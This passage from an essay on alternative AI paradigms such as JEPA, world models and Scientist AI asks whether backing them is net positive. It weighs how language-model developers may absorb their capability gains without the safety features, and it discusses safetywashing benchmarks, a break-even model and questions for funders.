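LLM-JEPA, by Hai Huang, LeCun and Randall Balestriero (September 2025), borrows even less of the design. It trains a language model on pairs of texts that mean the same thing, such as a request in English and the line of code that carries it out. The training minimises

text prediction error + λ × distance(*P*(*E*(English)), *E*(code))

The first term is ordinary language model training. The second comes from JEPA and trains the model to represent the request in a way that predicts the representation of the code. On one test, which asks for search patterns that match an English description, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from about 57% to about 71%. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports gains on mathematics and database questions as well. The main limitation it gives is that most text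 doesn't come in matching pairs.

The finished model still writes one word after another, with no planner or guardrail, so LeCun's criticism that language models are uncontrollable applies equally to it. According to *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026), adding a JEPA objective helps language models, but it can't replace ordinary text prediction in LLM-JEPA.

Researchers continued this work in 2026. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) aims to beat the data efficiency of ordinary language models with a method that doesn't need matching pairs. *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) builds on it to forecast several steps of a language model's reasoning, using the idea of abstract prediction without a JEPA's separate target encoder or predictor. In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) add a memory that brings back earlier training pairs, and report better results than LLM-JEPA on four sets of tasks.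 All three papers try to make language models better at what they already do. In its impact statement, *Semantic Tube Prediction* states that none of the work's possible consequences for society needs highlighting. Machine learning papers routinely include that sentence, but it is an odd fit here because the work strengthens language models, and JEPA is promoted partly as an improvement on them.

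These experiments are mostly small, and no frontier developer has said that it trains its main models this way. But adding a term to a training objective costs very little, and a developer would have no reason to announce it.

### Code World Model, and world models from other places

Meta's Code World Model (September 2025) uses only the general idea of predicting the effects of actions. It is a language model with 32 billion parameters and does not use JEPA. Meta trained it on records of programs running line by line. If a program sets a total to 3 and the next line doubles it, the model learns to write that the total is now 6. Meta also trained it on records of AI agents working on a computer, then used reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. With extra computing time for each problem, it repaired 65.8% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, then a popular test of software engineering.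 Its world model is part of the language model, learned by predicting more text. This can help it predict what its code will do, which a safety engineer might also find useful, but Meta presented it as a way to write better programs and added no guardrails like LeCun's.

World-model research also borrows from language models. VL-JEPA (December 2025), from Meta researchers and their colleagues, answers questions about images and video by predicting the meaning of an answer, which it puts into words only when needed. Its predictor starts from layers of a Llama language model. PAN, a 2025 world model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, likewise used a language model to predict what happens next. In November 2026 the university released PAN 2, which generates video of what may follow from an action described in words. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN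 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that the weights and code are available under a permissive licence, and that AI agents can use the model to see the likely outcome of an action before they take it. Those agents may well be language models.

The largest companies are building their own world models. *Scaling works* lists projects at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that an agent can move around in for a few minutes. DeepMind has tested SIMA 2, an agent built on its language model Gemini, in such scenes. Genie generates pixels, which LeCun advises against, so he deserves little credit or blame for it.

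LeCun therefore seems to have had little counterfactual effect on language models so far. The companies already had video encoders and simulators, and the gains from JEPA training come from modest experiments. But the predictor is about as easy to separate from the guardrails as it could be. It is trained first and works without them, and every group that joined it to a language model left them out. If JEPA gives the large gains LeCun expects, language model developers could take those gains without adopting the guardrails his safety argument depends on.

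A commenter on *Foom and doom 1*, Byrnes's essay about a sudden leap to superintelligence, suggests that combining a new paradigm with language models might help by making progress smoother and slower. Developers could add the new methods while these were still weak, and society would see the effects before they became overwhelming. Byrnes doubts this because he expects most of the work to go into making a new paradigm useful at all. The argument also holds only if combining them early doesn't make dangerous systems arrive sooner, which it could, because a product that earns money at every step usually attracts investment at every step.

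### A second frontier with its own money

LeCun's company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion in its first large funding round, which Sacra's *AMI Labs* dates to 10 March 2026. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, which implies about $4.5 billion after it. Jeff Bezos's investment company co-led the round, and Bezos also backed Flourish. Nvidia and Samsung, which also invested, sell hardware to language model developers and will do best if the two lines of AI grow side by side.

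AMI has far less to show in products. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says that it starts with fundamental research and can't release a product in three months. An early partner is Nabla, a French company that makes software for doctors. LeCun has given no firm date for the first world model, and AMI had not announced one by November 2026. Only research has come out so far. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, describes a study posted on 29 October in which LeCun and Balestriero claim that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That is a striking result about representations if it holds up, but it doesn't show that the small model could do a language model's work.

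Investors are funding similar companies too. *Scaling works* reports $1 billion for World Labs, the company of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, $310 million for Odyssey and more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, where David Silver wants to build superintelligence from reinforcement learning without imitating people. With AMI, the total is over $3.3 billion. Odyssey's chief executive compares today's general world models to OpenAI's GPT-2. This implies that the models are at an early stage, but investors will remember that GPT-2's successors were much more capable.

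These companies can succeed without displacing language models. LeCun told Wired that language models will probably become even more useful wherever writing code helps. He predicts that his systems will do what language models can't in factories, hospitals and robots, which would leave language models the work they already do. If he is right, success would add a second frontier, at least initially.

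The established labs are at least looking for new approaches themselves. According to the publication Transformer, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, sees a roughly 50% chance that human-level AI still needs one or two big ideas, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer architecture, to study new designs. This suggests that the forecast in Astral Codex Ten that labs won't pursue new paradigms while scaling still works was too strong.

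How much they could copy depends on what AMI publishes. AMI has promised to prioritize open-source code, and LeCun fiercely defends open models. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports that in November 2026 he accused Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "hyping the dangers" to get open models banned. Yet ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, describes AMI and its competitors as very secretive about their progress. Such secrecy protects a commercial lead, and the companies would maintain it only as long as it did so.

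### Safety as a selling point

In his 2026 discussion with Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes repeated an earlier complaint about people trying to build something more powerful than language models. He wrote that almost everyone he could think of in that line of work is "already branding their work in a way that vibes with safety". He hears them talk about controllability, robustness, adaptability and even interpretability. He expects these researchers to tell campaigners for a pause that they must all be on the same side, because the researchers don't like language models either.

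Byrnes doesn't think they are lying. His example is an unnamed researcher who worked on a new paradigm at a university, went through a training programme for AI safety researchers, and then continued much the same work for a higher salary at a nonprofit that describes itself as safety-focused. Byrnes thinks this man sincerely believes he is making AI safer but is only making it arrive sooner. He compares such people to environmentalists who do harm by opposing nuclear power. Their sincerity makes the problem harder for funders and regulators, who have no hidden motive to uncover.

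This is one person's impression of his field, and he gives no count. It also lumps together very different claims. Bengio has published a theorem and stated its assumptions, so critics can say which ones they doubt. The goals in LeCun's design really are explicit, but he only hopes that engineers will find the right ones. LeCun also ridicules most warnings about AI, so he is hardly trying to win over the people Byrnes is worried about.

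A builder of a new paradigm could fairly answer that "controllable" is an ordinary engineering word. A factory buying a robot wants to know whether it will follow instructions, and a supplier who can promise that can fairly say so. But the word misleads readers who take it as a promise about superintelligence. Builders could also argue that somebody will develop these systems anyway, and that it had better be someone who cares about control. That defence would be stronger if the control came with the component that other developers borrow. Even the version of V-JEPA 2 with a planner had no guardrail against harm, so a language model developer who wanted one would have to build it from scratch.

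## What the cases share, and how to judge whether a bet is net positive

Nobody has yet persuaded developers to give up scaled language models for something safer. In the seven cases, the ideas have been incorporated into language models, remained unbuilt, or attracted funding for new systems that are being developed alongside language models.

| Case | Safety property sought | Part useful to capabilities developers | Can they take it without the safety? | Publication policy | Outcome so far |
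|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Pursuit of goals that people recognise but can't write down | Training that makes a model follow instructions | Only partly: responsiveness comes with it, but developers choose the raters and can skip the later safety work | Open | Absorbed into standard language model training |
| Whole brain emulation | A real person's values | Working models of parts of a brain | Very easily, until the emulation is almost complete | Mostly open | No human emulation in sight, and little uptake |
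| Brain-like learning | Innate drives that make an agent care about people | The brain's learning algorithm, and perhaps curiosity | Byrnes studies only the drives, so borrowers should get mostly safety | Open about drives; Byrnes leaves the learning algorithm alone | Little uptake, and no safe reward function yet |
| Formal theories of agents | An understanding of reasoning before anyone builds a powerful reasoner | Possibly a general theory of reasoning | Unclear | Open at first; secret by default at MIRI from 2018 | No known uptake; MIRI's search for new foundations largely failed |
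| Formal verification | A proof of safety, or a calculated limit on risk | Proof checkers that reward correct reasoning | Very easily | Open tools; ARIA cancelled a secret part | Developers train models with proof checkers, but began before ARIA's tools existed |
| Scientist AI | Honest predictions from a system without goals | Accurate predictions, and agents built on them | Easily for the guardrail, less easily for honesty | Theory published, software promised | No full-sized system and no known uptake |
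| World models | A planner that keeps to written goals and guardrails | The learned predictor and its training method | Very easily | Many open papers and models; start-ups are secretive | Small-scale absorption, and a well-funded second frontier with few products |

RLHF is the clearest case of absorption. Developers have also trained language models with proof checkers and with LeCun's method, but these are weaker examples. The work with proof checkers owes little to ARIA, and the work with LeCun's method has mostly produced small experiments.

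Absorption is plausible for Scientist AI and whole brain emulation but hasn't visibly happened. Byrnes's work on drives and MIRI's theories have had little uptake of any kind.

In these seven cases, whether developers keep a paradigm's safety features seems to depend less on how much its inventors care about safety than on whether the system still works without those features. LeCun expects safety to come from limits on a capable predictor, but the researchers who joined that predictor to a language model left the limits out. ARIA's gatekeeper was also a limit around a capable model, and ARIA gave up on it. With RLHF, developers kept some safety because the same training made InstructGPT more useful and less likely to invent facts. Most of the cases are unfinished, and they can't show how often absorption happens.

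The parts that add capability also tend to come before the parts that add safety. LeCun's predictor works before anyone has written a guardrail, and a model of one brain region works long before anyone has emulated a whole person. A project that runs out of time or money halfway will probably have produced more capability than safety.

### A break-even model

A crude model shows how these considerations trade off. It is only an illustration, and none of its inputs is a measurement. Let *B* be the benefit if the alternative replaces language models, *C* the harm from any added capability that language model developers absorb, and *S* the good done by the safety that comes with it. Then

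Value = *p*(replacement) × *B* + *p*(absorption) × (*S* − *C*)

Suppose each of the bet's five steps has a 46% chance of success, which makes the chance of replacement about 2%, and suppose the chance of absorption is 20%. If developers absorb no safety, *S* is zero and the bet is net positive only if 0.02 × *B* is greater than 0.2 × *C*, which means *B* must be more than ten times *C*. If *S* is half of *C*, *B* must be more than five times *C*. If *S* is greater than *C*, absorption is itself a gain, and the bet is worth making even with no chance of replacement.

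Promoters often reply that the capability was coming anyway. Suppose that is true of 70% of the absorbed progress, but nobody else would have brought about replacement. The harm they cause falls to 0.3*C*, and with *S* at zero, *B* needs to be only three times *C*. But if 70% of the benefit would also have come without them, their contribution to the benefit is only 0.3*B*, and *B* must again be ten times *C*.

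A promoter who wants the lower threshold has to explain why rivals would find the useful component but wouldn't replace the current paradigm. LeCun's supporters could make a decent case, because Google also builds world models and shows no sign of giving up language models. The argument is much weaker for a small group working on an idea nobody else is funding, since the group may be the only source of the component too.

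Whether the bet is net positive depends heavily on the chance of replacement. With the illustrative risks used earlier, 20% for language models and 2% for the alternative, *B* is 18 percentage points. At the tenfold threshold, *C* has to stay below 1.8 points. If each year of acceleration adds one point of risk, also an illustrative figure, the bet is net negative only if absorption brings powerful AI forward by more than 21 months. Even Habryka's estimate for RLHF, at least four to eight weeks, is far shorter.

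If the chance of replacement is instead 0.1%, which may be generous for a single laboratory, *B* must be 200 times *C*, and an acceleration of about five weeks is enough to cancel the benefit. Whether the bet is net positive therefore depends on the difference between a 2% chance and a 0.1% chance, and nobody knows how to tell those apart for something that has never happened to general-purpose AI.

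Both probabilities also have to describe the same work. An evaluator can easily credit one laboratory with the whole paradigm's chance of replacing language models while blaming it only for the few techniques it published.

### Adding a second frontier

The formula leaves out the possibility that the alternative becomes a separate line of advanced AI. A fuller estimate would subtract the chance of that outcome multiplied by the danger it adds. The danger is smaller if the new line draws money and staff away from language models or helps persuade regulators that a safer option exists, and larger if competition makes both sides hurry. One bet can also lead to both absorption and a second frontier, as work on world models seems to be doing.

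How much danger a second frontier adds depends mainly on whether the alternative really is safer. With the same figures, and if the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.8 × 0.98, or 21.6%, which is 1.6 percentage points higher than with the first frontier alone. If the alternative is as dangerous as the first, the total is 36%, an increase of 16 points, and replacement wouldn't have reduced the risk either. A 10% chance of that outcome adds 1.6 points of expected risk, more than four times what a 2% chance of replacement would remove if the alternative were as safe as hoped.

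A new paradigm might also be harder to control than the old one. Reviewing past bans on technology, Sandberg finds that they can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. Many people want language models, but training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre. An AI that learned as efficiently as a brain might not need one, so governments might be unable to police its development, even if they could have policed frontier language models.

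A second paradigm is a hedge against the first going wrong, as supporters sometimes describe it, only if people can stop using the first. An investor who splits her savings between two companies loses only half if one collapses, but people who live with two dangerous technologies can be harmed by either. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) also gives some reason to doubt the hedge. It models two competing technological paths whose harms are uncertain and finds that there can be a motive to "double down" on the harmful one, contrary to the usual intuition in favour of diversifying. The model is about regulation and resources in general, so it doesn't settle the question for AI.

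### When a substitute stays an addition

*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) turns differential technological development into advice for governments and funders, and distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. Sandberg, who worked on the idea with Sandbrink, explains that a safety technology modifies the dangerous technology, as carbon capture does for a coal plant; a defensive technology reduces the harm without changing its source; and a substitute does the same job with less risk, as clean energy does.

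An alternative paradigm is a substitute if developers switch to it, and a safety technology if they add its safeguards to language models. It is neither if they take only a better predictor or a training trick from it.

The strategy works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. In the first version of their paper, from 2022, they add that the approach may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, which should encourage anyone hoping to displace language models now. They proposed the strategy in that version as a principle for responsible innovation, but in their 2023 revision they more modestly called it "one lens" for generating options that people should then consider more fully.

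Sandberg says the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict and usually mixed. Advanced AI under any paradigm is about as general-purpose as a technology can be.

Solar power is the most encouraging precedent. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% each time the total volume shipped has doubled, so five doublings cut it by two thirds. Governments and companies kept paying for solar power while it was uncompetitive, and it eventually became competitive. Supporters of an alternative paradigm can hope for the same if somebody funds the early years. However, coal plants had largely stopped getting cheaper by the time solar caught up, while language models are still improving quickly.

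Even solar power has so far partly added to the energy supply instead of replacing fossil fuels. The world burned more fossil fuel in 2024 than in any earlier year, because demand for energy also grew. Petroleum, which Sandberg also mentions, replaced whale oil as lamp fuel, but it later powered faster whaling ships, and whalers killed far more whales in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

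### Measuring capability externalities

Researchers could replace some of the guesses about *S* and *C* with measurements. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose that anyone who claims to have made AI safer should measure how much their method improves a specific safety goal, such as detecting anomalies, and how it affects ordinary tests of ability, such as scores in Atari games or accuracy at recognising images.

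Suppose a system recognises 60% of harmful plans and solves 50% of ordinary problems. Two methods each raise the first figure to 75%, but one leaves the second at 50% while the other raises it to 65%. Hendrycks and Mazeika would count the method that leaves problem-solving unchanged as a clear gain in safety. The effect of the other is mixed, because a more capable system can avoid some accidents but can also do more damage. They want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and the most cautious researchers to leave capability roughly unchanged.

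Five months before ChatGPT came out, they anticipated some of the later arguments about RLHF. They warned that training on people's preferences over everyday tasks can amount to making models more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models, and suggested modelling more lasting human values instead. They also pointed out that a better world model generally makes an agent more capable, though it may make the agent less likely to cause unintended harm.

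Their paper includes a questionnaire in which researchers state how their own work might hasten dangerous AI, and whether it helps with general goals such as prediction, planning, reasoning or efficiency. The answer to the second question would have to be yes for almost any alternative paradigm, because it can't replace language models without being good at such things. A better test for a whole paradigm is whether its systems are safer than language models of similar general ability. LawZero's plan to train small models of equal size with both approaches would be a start.

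Choosing the safety test is harder than it looks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. (Hendrycks and Mazeika were both among the researchers, so this isn't independent support for their approach.) For 26 language models trained to chat or follow instructions, they did the following:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the tests on a common scale.
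2. They found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a single capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues arranged every benchmark so that a higher score means greater safety.

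| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −28% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
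| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone passes off such an improvement as progress in safety.

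If a promoter cites better scores on a benchmark like TruthfulQA as evidence that a new paradigm is safer, language models may therefore soon match those scores just by getting larger. Resistance to sycophancy would be a better advantage to claim, because the more capable language models in the study did worse at it. Ren and colleagues also found that the models' knowledge of ethics rose with capability while their ethical behaviour in games did not, which recalls Byrnes's point about sociopaths. But they warn against relying on this distinction between knowledge and behaviour without measuring each case.

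LawZero hopes that Scientist AI will be well calibrated, but even the choice of formula for measuring calibration can matter. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns its answers a 60% probability is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always assigns its answers a 90% probability is less well calibrated, yet its score is 0.05, because the Brier score also improves with accuracy. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure of calibration error alone.

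This research still doesn't supply a value for *C*. It compares finished models, so it can show that more capable models score better on a benchmark, but not whether the research that improved the score also made them more capable. That would require testing the same model with and without the new method. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and a planner trained on video might show quite different correlations.

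The most informative test of an alternative paradigm would be to add its main component to a language model and measure how much the model improves. Unfortunately, a capabilities developer would run the same experiment. LLM-JEPA measured what a language model could gain from LeCun's training objective, and publishing the paper made the method available to everyone. A cautious group could run the test privately on a small model before deciding what to publish, though a small trial might miss benefits that appear only at scale.

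### What to find out before backing a bet

A funder could first test separability by asking an engineer who cares only about performance to remove the safety features from the design. If the rest still works well, the funder should assume that *S* is close to zero unless somebody can make developers keep those features. Users may also disable them. American nuclear weapons were given electronic locks in the 1960s, but military commanders resented them, and Sandberg notes that the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros.

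Legal liability might help here. Gans finds that holding companies liable for harm after it happens works better in many situations than restricting a technology in advance. Liability would give developers a reason to keep a guardrail that prevents ordinary accidents. It does much less to prevent extinction, because no court could award damages afterwards.

The funder should also ask what will exist if the project gets only halfway, and who could use it. Benson-Tilsen thinks that almost any halfway point towards emulation is harmful. Some projects can make a halfway result safer by changing the order of the work, for instance by developing guardrails for today's weak planners before building a stronger predictor. Starting with safety also makes engineering sense. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the American defence department, that people make about 75% of the decisions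 critical to a system's safety early in its development.

Named competitors with money and a timetable are useful evidence of what others would do anyway. Flourish, for example, expects a breakthrough in understanding the cortex by about 2031. A project that would publish the same findings in 2030 speeds up progress by at most one year, and by less if Flourish is ahead of schedule. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a small example of how to report this effect honestly. Researchers who built games to test whether agents behave morally had also made a popular software library generate text faster. They listed this as a contribution to capabilities, then explained that it mattered little because other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

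Hendrycks and Mazeika also think that safety researchers rarely need to advance capabilities themselves, because they can wait for the rest of the field to do it and study the results. Christiano's defence of RLHF is the main counterargument. A funder who accepts it should still ask which specific safety experiment can't wait, and why.

Promoters are often vaguest about who would switch. They should be able to name the companies or governments that would give up language models, and say how much performance these would accept losing and what would make them stop rather than run both. Even if the new system is better, most buyers will have no reason to discard the old one. LeCun himself expects language models to become more useful. Bengio's answer is more complete, because he wants governments to require proof of safety once a competitive safe system exists. His bet then depends on politics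 as much as on machine learning, so the funder should judge its prospects in both and perhaps pay for some of the political work.

Several of these answers come from people who would benefit if the bet were judged net positive. Ren and colleagues list three reasons capabilities research gets treated as safety research: companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and other people assume that anything from a well-known safety team is about safety. Better evaluators would still have some disagreement, though. Nielsen has often heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive.

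The funder also needs to know whether publication can wait. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that don't reflect radar. According to Sandberg, he was told that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. Since military censors missed the value of that work, a researcher who sees no use in language models for a result shouldn't be very confident that it has none.

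The best time to agree on publication rules is before anyone has a discovery to announce or a rival to beat. A grant could require the group to hold back a new component until it has tested the safety features that go with it. The grant could also name someone outside the project to decide on release and, as Nielsen advises, to review that decision regularly.
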